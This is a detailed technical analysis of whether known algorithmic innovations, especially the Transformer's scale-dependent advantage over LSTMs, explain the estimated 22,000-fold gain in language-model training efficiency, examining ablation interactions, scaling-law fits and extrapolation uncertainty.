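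For 2019 to 2023, however, the speedrun rate implies a 6.77-fold gain, while the experiments by Gundlach and his co-authors predict only a 2.85-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that some of the difference comes from tricks that suit only the speedrun, but he thinks the experiments probably missed some innovations too. Even if missed innovations explained the whole difference, a factor of about 2.4, a gap of more than 100-fold would remain.

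Testing components at one model size also cannot show whether their gains grow with compute. The 76-fold total is for models trained with about 10^15 FLOP, whereas the headline figure comes from models that mostly used hundreds to millions of times more. Gundlach and colleagues did repeat the LSTM comparison at several sizes, and the gain rose from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Replacing 7.9 with 29, and leaving everything else unchanged, would raise the total to about 280-fold and reduce the gap to about 80-fold.

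## Whether gains multiply when innovations are combined

Innovations might improve efficiency more when combined than their separate gains suggest. For example, a new activation function might do little in an old model but a lot in one that already has better normalisation. Tests that add changes to an old model one at a time would then miss much of the gain that developers got from using them all. To explain the whole 290-fold gap, such interactions between changes would have to supply a little over eight doublings of efficiency, more than the six or so in the 76-fold total.

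### The combined gain was smaller than the product

Gundlach and colleagues checked for interactions by building a "Retro" Transformer that resembles the 2017 original. It reverses four newer choices at once by using GeLU, sine and cosine position signals, LayerNorm after each processing step, and an older learning-rate schedule. The separate gains of the newer components multiply to 3.55, but the complete modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one.

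In the LSTM comparison, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. The prediction multiplies the measured gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, roughly 6, by the 3.55 for the later components, so the shortfall is largely the one already found for those components. The comparison therefore provides no separate evidence about how the switch to the Transformer interacts with later changes.

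The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33, like the 7.9, comes from fitted curves, but the individual training runs give 2.7. The component gains also appear to come from individual runs, so 2.7 is probably the fairer figure to compare with 3.55. The combined gain would then be about a quarter below the product, instead of more than 60% below.

### Why removal tests can overstate gains

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing the language model to a modern car with the engine of a 1908 Ford Model T. The car might run far worse than the original Model T because the old engine is incompatible with the other parts. Anyone who judged the modern engine by this swap would overrate it, and could overrate every other part the same way.

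If the gains from two components are independent, they multiply, so their logarithms should add up to the logarithm of the total gain. Suppose adding component A to the old recipe gives a log gain of a, adding B gives b, and adding both gives a + b + i. The interaction i is positive if the components help each other, negative if their benefits overlap, and zero if their gains multiply exactly.

Adding A alone to the old recipe gives a gain of a, and adding B alone gives b. These sum to the total gain minus i. Removing A from the full recipe leaves only B, so the gain falls by a + i. Removing B reduces it by b + i. The two reductions sum to a + b + 2i, which is the total gain plus i.

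For example, suppose A alone has a gain of 2, B alone has a gain of 4, and the pair has a gain of 16:

| Test | Gain from A | Gain from B | Product | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each to the old recipe | 2 | 4 | 8 | a + b |
| Use both together | – | – | 16 | a + b + i |
| Remove each from the new recipe | 4 | 8 | 32 | a + b + 2i |

When innovations work better together than apart, tests that add each one to an old model understate their total gain, and tests that remove each one from a modern model overstate it. Gundlach and colleagues used removal tests, so the shortfall they found suggests that the components do work better together. Forethought summarises the result as showing that the additions "are not multiplicative", but the 3.55 figure comes from removing components from a modern model.

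The same rule holds for four components if they interact only in pairs. But three or four components can also have a joint effect that no pair has. A removal test counts that effect once for every component involved, so its excess no longer equals the shortfall in an addition test.

For the Retro Transformer's measured total of 1.33, the pairs-only rule implies that the gains from adding the changes one at a time would multiply to about 0.5. This is odd, because it means the changes would on balance make the old model worse. A total of 2.7 would imply a more plausible product of about 2.1. Either the 1.33 is too low or components interact in groups larger than pairs.

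### What this means for the gap

At the scale tested, interactions among these changes cannot close the gap. Gundlach and colleagues measured the 7.9-fold gain by comparing complete models, so it already includes any benefit from combining the changes. Even if the predicted 21.7-fold gain were correct, combining it with the estimates from the literature would give a total of about 208-fold, leaving a gap of more than 100-fold.

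AdamW is an exception. Since both models use it, the measured total leaves out any interaction between the optimiser and the architecture.

The estimates for mixture of experts, training data and tokenisers are also less secure, because Gundlach and colleagues multiplied them into the total without testing them alongside the other changes. A modern model might, for instance, gain more from better data than an LSTM would. But such interactions would have to contribute a factor of about 290 to close the gap at this scale, while the three innovations themselves contribute a factor of less than 10.

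### An extreme case of incompatible parts

*Cramming* (2022) describes an experiment in which mismatched components did worse than a completely old recipe. The researchers trained BERT, a Transformer that fills in missing words, for one day on a single graphics processor. They improved its architecture, training settings and data, then returned each group to its original state. The scores are averages on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests:

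| Recipe | GLUE score |
|---|---|
| All improvements | 78.6 |
| Original data, other improvements kept | 77.3 |
| Original training settings, other improvements kept | 50.2 |
| Original architecture, other improvements kept | 27.7 |
| Everything original | 52.2 |

The losses from the three separate reversals total 80.6 points, about three times the 26.4 points lost by reversing everything at once. The main reason is that the new learning-rate schedule is too aggressive for a model that normalises after each step. Moving normalisation before each step stabilises training and makes higher learning rates possible, but does little by itself. Adding this change alone would therefore have shown only a small benefit, even though removing it caused a huge loss.

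When the researchers kept a few essential changes, the original architecture scored 76.7 and the original training settings scored 78.1. The three reversals then lowered the score by only 3.7 points in total. Most of the improvement came from the changes the researchers had kept.

The same incompatibility may have inflated the gain of 1.87 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for moving normalisation, although they reduced this risk by tuning the learning rate for each variant.

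### Tests in which gains nearly multiply

Other experiments have found much smaller interactions. Sanderson and colleagues added LayerNorm, rotary encoding and FlashAttention to a plain model, separately and then together. In the smaller model, the separate gains multiply to 3.65, and the measured total was 3.48, about 5% lower. In the larger model, they multiply to 1.92, and the total was 1.80, about 6% lower. These shortfalls may be noise. The one in the smaller model disappears if the 1.06 measured for FlashAttention, which is noise, is left out.

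*Learnable Multipliers* (2026) compares all four combinations of two changes in a model with about half a billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens. One change replaces Adam with Muon, a newer optimiser designed for the large grids of numbers that make up most of a model. The other lets the model learn the overall scale of those grids. Muon alone raised the average benchmark score from 30.80% to 31.88%. Learning the scale added 1.21 percentage points with Adam and 1.10 with Muon, so the combined gain was only about a tenth of a point less than the sum of the separate gains.

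The most thorough test of this kind is in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, where Sengupta (2026) combined five changes in a model with 51.5 million parameters. He trained a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each with two random starting points. On average, mixture of experts lowered the loss by 0.098, Muon by 0.051, a partial replacement for attention called Gated DeltaNet by 0.037, and extra normalisation by 0.019. The fifth change, a gate on the output of attention, made almost no difference on average.

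Sengupta concludes that the gains mostly combine, with small interactions, some helpful and some harmful, that recurred in the repeated runs. Mixture of experts lowered the loss by about 0.022 more with extra normalisation than without it, while Muon lowered it by about 0.024 less with Gated DeltaNet than without it. If the exponent and irreducible loss that Gundlach and colleagues use also apply here, a loss difference of 0.024 is equivalent to about 15% of training compute.

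The helpful and harmful interactions nearly cancel. If the changes interact only in pairs, Sengupta's figures imply that all five together lower the loss by 0.203. Adding each change on its own to the plain model and summing the effects would give 0.194, and removing each on its own from the full model would give 0.212, both within about 5% of that total.

However, larger groups of changes probably do interact somewhat. Based on the pairwise figures, the attention gate should make almost no difference to the plain model, but it lowered the loss by 0.019 in the one run where Sengupta added it alone, about five times the typical variation between repeated runs. The 16 combinations he chose also cannot fully separate the interaction within a pair from the joint effect of the other three changes.

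Muon and Gated DeltaNet are too recent to explain progress before 2023, but mixture of experts is not. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) provides another check on how mixture of experts interacts with other changes. Its two changes to the Transformer were to square the activation function's output and to mix information from neighbouring tokens inside attention. Together they made training 1.71 times as efficient in an ordinary Transformer but 1.45 times as efficient in a mixture of experts, so multiplying the separate gains would overstate the total by about 18%. Sengupta found that mixture of experts mostly helped more alongside other changes, so the evidence is mixed. In both cases, the interactions are far too small to account for a 290-fold gap.

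### Why many published comparisons cannot settle the question

Developers often introduce changes in sequence and report the improvement at each step. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), for example, describes a test that updates the data first, then the architecture, then the training settings. The improvements in such a sequence always add up to the total, whether or not the changes interact. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) notes this about its own results and adds that the size of each improvement depends on the order. In the two-component example, the measured gain from whichever component is added second includes the interaction. Public training contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun have the same limitation.

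*Apertus* (2025) comes closer to a useful test. It tested changes separately in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then combined the successful ones in a 3-billion-parameter model. The combined recipe reached the baseline's loss with 30–40% fewer tokens, which is roughly a 1.4- to 1.7-fold gain in token efficiency. But because the separate and combined tests used different model sizes, any difference between the product of the separate gains and the combined gain could reflect size as well as interactions between the changes.

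Estimates of interactions are also easy to get wrong. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports an apparent interaction of -0.69 between a model's architecture and how its training data were prepared. The researchers had used the same random seed for both architectures, but 53 of the 140 parameter blocks common to both still started with different values. After they copied the starting values from one model to the other, the estimate changed to +0.07 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

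### Interactions can change with architecture and scale

Two changes can have nearly independent benefits in one architecture and overlapping benefits in another. *OmniOpt* (2026) tests two refinements to Muon in a billion-parameter Transformer. Each refinement alone gave a perplexity of 13.64, and both together gave 13.58. In a model built with Gated DeltaNet, each refinement still helped alone, but the benefits were no longer additive.

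Some interactions between innovations become visible only in long training runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) examines Canon layers, which mix information between nearby tokens. These layers help most in architectures that otherwise do little of this mixing, so their benefit overlaps with that of other components that do it. The differences between architectures disappeared in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, but they were clear with a trillion tokens and persisted in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

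Gundlach and colleagues used about 72 million tokens per run in their component tests, so they could easily have missed interactions of this kind. But an overlap like the one with Canon layers would make the combined gain smaller. Interactions that appear at larger scale would help close the gap only if the components strengthened each other.

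## The case that gains grow with scale

Most of the models behind the headline rate used hundreds to millions of times more compute than the models in the ablations. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this difference explains most of the gap. In their view, a very small number of innovations made the scaling curve steeper, so the advantage of these innovations over older methods grew with training compute.

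Forethought largely accepts this argument and describes how gains that grow with scale could look like a steady stream of inventions. Suppose researchers measure progress against the LSTM. After the Transformer arrives in 2017, training runs grow every year, and the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with them. Anyone who assumes that gains are the same at every scale, as Ho and colleagues did in their preferred formula, will conclude that developers found further improvements.

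Josephson and his co-authors had proposed something similar before Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments. They divided innovations into those that help at any scale and those whose benefits appear only with a lot of compute. Josephson guessed that the second group had produced perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, and he put the Transformer's contribution at 10 to 50 times or more. But his team based this classification on published results and small tests, and had not compared architectures across many sizes.

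### The scaling experiments

Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models: the modern Transformer from their ablations, the older-style "Retro" Transformer, and an LSTM. The Transformers ranged from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. All were trained on the same web text. Each run used 40 tokens per parameter, twice the ratio in the ablations, so that every model would train long enough to reach the best loss for its compute.

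The best learning rate changes with a model's size, so using one rate throughout would favour some sizes over others. For each family, Gundlach and colleagues tested eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, in short trials that used 5% of the recommended amount of text. They used the results to estimate the best rate at each size, then fitted a power law that set the rate for every full run.

For each family, they then found the lowest loss that any model had reached with a given amount of compute. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted the scaling law to the points from 10^16 FLOP upwards:

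| Model | Exponent α | Coefficient A | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 0.999 |
| Older-style Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 0.998 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 0.980 |

Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for the modern Transformer, which has a scaling exponent of 0.093, and about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM, which has an exponent of 0.067.

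### The gain as a function of compute

Let f be the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM trained with compute C. Setting the two fitted curves equal gives

39.7·C^(-0.067) = 86.2·(C/f)^(-0.093)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) · C^(1 - 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 · C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the gain would rise by nearly half every year even without new innovations.

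The fitted curves can be checked against the reported gains of 7.9 and 29. The total losses of 5.3 and 4.4 at which these apply are reducible losses of 3.4 and 2.5, and a model needs compute of (A/ℓ)^(1/α) to reach a reducible loss of ℓ:

| Reducible loss | LSTM compute (FLOP) | Transformer compute (FLOP) | Gain from these figures | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 1.25 × 10^15 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
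| 2.5 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 25 | 29 |

Rounding can explain the differences. Dividing by an exponent of 0.067 means raising A/ℓ to roughly the fifteenth power, so even the fourth decimal place matters. An LSTM exponent of 0.0667, which also rounds to 0.067, would give gains of 8.0 and 30.

A more serious problem is that both gains depend on parts of the curves with little or no data. The Transformer reaches a reducible loss of 3.4 at about an eighth of the compute where its fit begins, which may be why the individual training runs give a gain of 5.9 at that loss instead of 7.9. At the other end, the 29-fold gain seems to require extending the LSTM's line to eight to ten times the compute of its largest run, which used only about 10^17 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. By the same rule, the largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the fitted data span only a 10- to 20-fold range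 of compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extend the lines further and estimate a gain of about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. They cite earlier estimates of 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 FLOP from Sanderson and colleagues and 60-fold from Ho and colleagues. However, the Transformer's gain in Ho and colleagues' own fits was only 7.2- to 9.6-fold. The 60-fold figure is close to the 61-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown found on a translation task.

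### Which other innovations depend on scale

The modern and older-style Transformers have nearly the same exponent. Their fitted curves imply that the modern version's advantage grows by about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, so it would take about seven such increases to double. Gundlach and colleagues treat this advantage as scale-invariant and infer that none of the four changes between the two versions affects the exponent much by itself. This is plausible, but they did not run a scaling experiment for each change, and one change could steepen the curve while another flattens it.

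In a separate test of the optimiser, a Transformer trained with SGD had almost the same exponent as one trained with AdamW, although training with SGD was less stable.

The other innovation that Gundlach and colleagues consider scale-dependent is Chinchilla's recipe for dividing compute between parameters and text. Forethought would add mixture of experts, citing one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

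### Whether architecture changes the exponent

Several earlier studies found that a better architecture lowers the loss at every scale without making the loss curve steeper. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, whose recurrent structure is substantially different, on increasing shares of a billion-word dataset. The loss fell with an exponent of about 0.066 for both. Four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5% worse than two-layer ones but improved at the same rate as the data grew. Two quite different speech recognition models also shared an exponent. Hestness and colleagues said they had yet to find anything that changed the exponent.

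*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) compared translation models with about 300 million parameters. One was a Transformer throughout, while another used a Transformer to process the source sentence and an LSTM to generate the translation. A single data-scaling exponent fitted the results for both.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses the statistics of a text to predict how quickly loss falls with more data. It predicts an exponent between 0.12 and 0.17 for WikiText, and the measured values were between 0.13 and 0.17. If the text largely determines the exponent, architecture has less room to change it. But the GPT-2-style and Llama-style models in these tests are Transformers, so the match does not show that an LSTM would improve as quickly.

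Another difference is that these exponents describe how the loss falls as the amount of text grows, whereas those of Gundlach and colleagues describe how it falls as compute grows. If two architectures benefit equally from more text, but one needs a faster-growing number of parameters to do so, that one will have the smaller exponent in compute.

Two architectures can have equal data exponents but different compute exponents, and Hestness and colleagues' results contain a small example. As the number of training tokens D grew, the best model size grew in proportion to D^0.69 for a two-layer LSTM and D^0.78 for a four-layer LSTM. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, it grows as D^1.69 for the first and D^1.78 for the second. Dividing the shared data exponent of 0.0656 by these powers gives compute exponents of about 0.039 and 0.037, a difference of about 5%. (Both are well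 below 0.067 partly because Hestness and colleagues did not subtract an irreducible loss.)

The closest precedent for Gundlach and colleagues' result comes from speech. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and Transformers to predict the next moments of recorded speech. Loss fell toward the same irreducible level for both architectures as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer. The LSTM did better at small sizes, but the Transformer's steeper curve meant that it would eventually overtake the LSTM.

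The Transformer's gain in speech, calculated the same way, grows as C^0.15, or about 1.4 times for each tenfold increase in compute. This supports the idea that the gain depends on scale, but the growth is much slower than the 1.9 times implied by the experiments on text. One possible reason is that Droppo and Elibol made more improvements to their LSTMs. They normalised each layer, added residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it), and used more layers in larger models. Speech is also a different kind of data, so the comparison cannot show how much these additions mattered.

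Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures and found large differences in how much they benefited from scale. They fitted a straight line to each architecture's results, with a higher slope meaning faster improvement with compute:

| Architecture | Slope |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.54 |
| Transformer with gated activation functions | 0.49 |
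| Lightweight convolutions, which combine only nearby tokens | 0.32 |
| Performer, which uses a cheaper approximation of attention | 0.25 |
| Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts | 0.23 |

Small modifications to the Transformer left the slope nearly unchanged, which agrees with the finding that the modern and older-style Transformers scale alike. Replacing or approximating attention lowered the slope considerably. Some alternatives matched or beat the Transformer at small sizes and then fell behind, so someone who tested only small models would miss an advantage that depends on scale.

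The Switch Transformer's low slope seems to contradict Forethought's view of mixture of experts, but Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled the largest Switch model poorly. They also tested no LSTMs. They counted the compute for a single pass through the model and did not subtract an irreducible loss, so their slopes are not directly comparable with an exponent such as 0.093.

### Whether the LSTM had a fair test

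How fast the gain grows with scale depends on the difference between the two exponents, which is only 0.026. If Gundlach and colleagues trained their larger LSTMs less well than their smaller ones, the LSTM's curve would be too flat and the gain would appear to grow faster than it does.

They acknowledge this risk, having found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and say better settings could even change how the gap grows. As a warning, they point out that researchers long thought SGD was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a recent study found only a small difference with the right settings.

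Some of their choices are well supported. Turning off dropout helped the LSTM rather than putting it at a disadvantage. The irreducible loss of 1.9 also seems reasonable. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted this value within a range of 1.3 to 2.2, they got a result near 1.9 for all three families, and fixing it at other values between 1.6 and 2.2 had relatively little effect on the exponents.

Their Transformer exponent of 0.093 is also close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that other researchers found with the same tokeniser and slightly different data, but this supports only the Transformer half of the comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues' Transformers had an exponent of about 0.15 with another tokeniser and dataset. That difference between two sets of Transformers is more than twice the difference between the Transformer and the LSTM. The exponents may therefore be quite different under other conditions,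 even if the comparison is sound for these models and this text.

The short 128-token passages probably favour the LSTM, since Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs matched Transformers at predicting tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

However, the training procedure also limited how much of each passage the LSTM could learn from. When an LSTM makes an error, the training algorithm works backwards through the text to adjust how the network used earlier tokens. Gundlach and colleagues stopped this process after 32 tokens, a setting from earlier work on LSTMs, whereas the Transformer could learn from links across all 128 tokens. This limit might matter more for larger models, which have already learned the short-range patterns. If so, it would flatten the LSTM's curve, but Gundlach and colleagues do not report a test with a longer cut-off.

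The LSTMs in the main comparison also all have one layer, while the Transformers deepen from 2 layers to 16 as they grow. The model dimensions imply that the largest Transformer has more than half of its parameters in these layers and the rest in its table of token vectors. The largest LSTM still has about 94% of its parameters in the table. The Transformers therefore gained far more processing capacity as they grew, which could make their curve steeper over this range.

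Gundlach and colleagues respond that two-layer LSTMs performed worse at every size they tested and had a smaller exponent. To support using one layer, they also cite Droppo and Elibol, who recommended one layer for every 256 units of width. That suggests one layer for most of the LSTMs here, since the widest has 384 units. But it also implies that larger LSTMs should have more layers, so the one-layer curve becomes less trustworthy the further it is extended.

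### Whether recurrence or the old recipe flattened the curve

LSTMs may scale poorly because their memory is small. An LSTM layer carries a single list of numbers from one token to the next. Doubling the length of that list roughly quadruples the number of parameters needed to update it, so each added number takes more parameters than the last. *M²RNN* (2026) argues that this small memory mostly explains why LSTMs do worse than Transformers and newer recurrent networks, many of which store a grid of numbers for the same number of parameters.

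But an LSTM-like network can scale well even with a list for its memory. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, simplified the LSTM so that each number in its memory updates separately, then used it in place of attention in a modern network with 24 to 32 layers. The new network also had residual connections, normalisation and the ordinary processing layers of a Transformer. They trained it and a standard Transformer on the same amount of text at four sizes and measured perplexity, where lower is better:

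| Approximate parameters | Adapted LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 18.40 | 17.00 |
| 1.4 billion | 13.11 | 12.90 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.87 | 10.97 |
| 7 billion | 9.16 | 9.55 |

The adapted LSTM started behind and finished ahead, the opposite of what Gundlach and colleagues' curves would predict for an ordinary LSTM. The comparison is limited because Danieli and colleagues matched the models by size and training text instead of compute. They also tried only three learning rates per model, so part of the difference could come from tuning.

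*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison that does count compute. The xLSTM is a descendant of the LSTM that stores its memory as a grid and alternates recurrent layers with the same kind of processing layers that a Transformer uses. Across 672 training runs, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, the xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer for the same compute.

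Some of this advantage comes from the 8,192-token passages in the main tests. The compute needed for attention grows with the square of a passage's length, while the compute needed for the xLSTM's memory grows linearly. Beck and colleagues suggest that the xLSTM does better because its memory uses less compute, which leaves more for a larger model.

Both results make it unlikely that recurrence alone causes poor scaling. They don't show that the LSTMs of 2014 would have scaled well, because both networks borrow heavily from the Transformer. The LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues tested may have scaled poorly because it lacked the deep stack of layers, residual connections and normalisation that their Transformers had along with attention. Their comparison changes all of these at once, so it can measure their combined advantage but can't attribute it to attention. Their component tests can't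 separate the effects either, since a change that barely affects a Transformer's scaling exponent might still be essential for scaling a recurrent network.

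## How far scale-dependent gains close the gap

At small scale, the known innovations leave a factor of about 290 unexplained. Most of it is explained if the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing with scale as the fitted curves imply. Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023, and estimate that an LSTM would need about 3,360 times as much compute to match a Transformer at that scale. This would reduce the unexplained part of the headline 22,000-fold gain to a factor of about 6.5. In doublings, the estimate accounts for nearly 12 of the headline 14.4, compared with about 6 for the small-scale tests.

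### What goes into the 3,360

The total is the product of three factors, one of which changed a great deal between the first version of the paper and the latest one:

| Factor at the 2023 compute level | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 725 | 352 |
| Better division of compute between parameters and text | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 2.6 |
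| Total | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Left unexplained out of 22,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

In the latest version, the two scale-dependent changes in the first two rows supply 88% of the total, counted in doublings.

The 3.7 figure comes from correcting a mistake about how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and text should grow at the same rate, the recipe they used for Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the 2020 advice to the use of small models, a parameter count that left out the tables of token vectors, and a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of training. Gundlach and colleagues assume Hoffmann's scaling law is correct and use it to calculate the loss a developer would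 reach at each budget by following the 2020 advice. They then find the smaller budget that would reach the same loss with the best division. The two recipes divide compute in nearly the same way at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested but differ more at larger ones, so the gain grows with compute.

The true gain may be smaller. For a model the size of PaLM, Ho and colleagues cut their estimate from 4 in the March version to 1.6 in the NeurIPS version. It is also unclear how many developers followed the 2020 advice. GPT-3 and PaLM probably came close to it, with about 1.7 and 1.4 tokens per parameter instead of the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, but for many other models, outsiders don't know the developers' reasoning.

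Gundlach and colleagues trained their Transformers with a sensible amount of text, then estimated by calculation how an early Transformer would have done under the 2020 advice. If the gain from correcting that advice is less than 3.7×, the gain from switching from the LSTM is correspondingly more than 352×, so the total hardly changes.

The 2.6 for scale-invariant changes appears to combine the modern Transformer's 1.33-fold advantage over the Retro one with the 2-fold estimate for mixture of experts. Holding the 1.33 constant is cautious, because that advantage rises to about 2 at the 2023 budget in the fitted curves. Using 2 instead would raise the total to about 5,000 and leave a 4.4-fold gap.

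The figure of 3,360 excludes gains from better data and tokenisers. Multiplying it by the rough estimates for these gains used in the small-scale total, 3 and 1.6, would bring it to about 16,000, within a factor of 1.4 of the headline figure.

### Two versions in circulation

Much of the published commentary uses the first version's numbers. Epoch AI's essay of February 2026 and Forethought's notes of August 2026 both give a total gain of more than 20,000 times, based on the first version's 21,400. That figure applies to the compute level of 2025, roughly 10^23 FLOP, whereas the 22,000 figure covers only the period up to 2023. The two numbers nearly match by coincidence, so comparing them directly makes the gap seem completely closed.

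The revision also shows that the measurements only loosely constrain the total. The extrapolated gain for 2023 fell by half between the two versions, even though the Transformer's measured gain rose from 6.28 to 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and from 26 to 29 at a loss of 4.4. The later version includes larger LSTMs, with up to 20.5 million parameters instead of 11.2 million, and a slight change in the slope of the fitted line is enough to outweigh a larger gain at the scales where the models were compared.

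### Which model gets the 2023 budget

Because the gain grows with compute, it depends on which model has the 2023 budget. The published curves for the LSTM and the older-style Transformer allow a check. These are calculations from the fitted coefficients, not results that Gundlach and colleagues report:

| Model given 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Reducible loss it reaches | Compute the other model needs | Gain |
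|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.31 | 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP | about 230 |
| Older-style Transformer | 0.81 | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | about 1,400 |

The published factors of 352 and 3.7 multiply to about 1,300, close to the 1,400 in the second row, so the reconstruction seems to measure how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer of 2023. That is the right measure for this comparison, because Ho and colleagues describe their 22,000 as the extra compute that would have produced the same improvement without better methods. If the starting point is instead an LSTM run of the 2023 size, switching to a Transformer would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 230. Including the other changes raises that factor to about 600, which would leave a gap of about 37-fold.

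Rounding could explain the difference between 1,300 and 1,400, because LSTM exponents that round to 0.067 give gains from about 900 to about 2,200.

The choice of compute level matters as well. The 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is a trend line through notable models, and the largest runs were well above it. Chinchilla, trained a year earlier, used about 45 times as much. On the other hand, most of the models behind the headline rate used less than the trend value. The same calculation at three levels, with the other changes held at 2.6, gives very different gaps:

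| Compute given to the Transformer | Calculated total | Left unexplained out of 22,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP, near the middle of the headline data | about 740 | 30 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 trend | about 3,600 | 6 |
| 6 × 10^23 FLOP, Chinchilla | about 13,000 | 1.7 |

The fit behind the headline rate mixes models from across this range, so no row is obviously the correct one to compare with it. If gains depend on scale as strongly as the curves imply, the single figure of 22,000 does not measure progress at any particular scale, and some of the remaining gap may be an artefact of comparing it with a figure for one scale.

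### Which years the 22,000 covers

Ho and colleagues counted the 22,000 from 2014, not from 2012 as Gundlach and colleagues have it. If the period really starts in 2012, the headline figure has to be larger. Halving every eight months for eleven years compounds to 2^16.5, or about 93,000, and the unexplained part rises from 6.5 to about 28. (The unrounded halving time of 7.5 months would give about 200,000 and leave a factor of 59.)

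The starting date could arguably also be later. The kind of LSTM in the experiments existed in 2012, but most of its settings come from work that Melis, Dyer and Blunsom published in 2017, after years of experience with such networks. If it represents the practice of 2017, only six years separate it from the models of 2023. An eight-month halving time predicts a 512-fold gain over those years, so the reconstructed gain would be more than six times too large.

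The truth is probably somewhere between these cases. Starting the count in 2014 is reasonable, but then part of the 22,000 should come from improvements to LSTMs between 2014 and 2017. The experiments leave those improvements out because they use a well-tuned LSTM. The improvements could plausibly account for some of the missing 6.5, or for more than 6.5, in which case the Transformer's extrapolated gain is too high.

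### How fragile the extrapolation is

In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho mainly objects to how far the conclusions extend beyond the experiments. The experiments run from about 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and stop below 10^17 for the LSTMs, while the first version of the paper draws conclusions up to 10^23. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. He adds that the gain might grow at a different rate at larger scales, so a trend found in tiny models may not continue in large ones. He would like to see the experiment repeated with more compute, and says the project had little of it.

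For the LSTM, the extrapolation is longer than five orders of magnitude. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with the 2023 budget, which is more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Nobody is likely to check this directly, but an experimenter could test whether the LSTM and Transformer lines keep separating at 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP, which would remove much of the uncertainty.

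Gundlach and colleagues measured how sensitive the total is to the difference between the exponents by changing that difference by 25% in either direction. When they kept the curve's value fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where their fits begin, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead held the coefficient A fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

The narrower range is more credible, because holding A fixed pivots the line around a run of a single FLOP and so moves it away from the measured points. A 25% change in the difference in exponents is only 0.0065, but adjusting the LSTM's exponent by that amount with A fixed would shift its predicted reducible loss at 10^16 FLOP by more than 20%. The experiments rule out a shift that large, but they don't rule out a different slope beyond the range of the data.

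Even the narrower range doesn't settle whether the known innovations account for the headline figure. At the low end, 485, a factor of about 45 would remain unexplained, while at the high end, 35,860, the innovations would more than account for the headline figure. A 25% error is plausible, given the doubts about whether the larger LSTMs had a fair test.

### Whether the headline data show the same pattern

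If the Transformer's growing lead produced most of the measured progress, progress in the data behind the headline rate should look faster after 2017, once developers had Transformers and began to scale them up. Ho and colleagues compared the rates before and after several cutoff years. They found a much shorter halving time after the start of 2017, but only slight differences in the same direction at the other cutoffs, up to 2020. They do not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration, partly because there are few models from before 2017.

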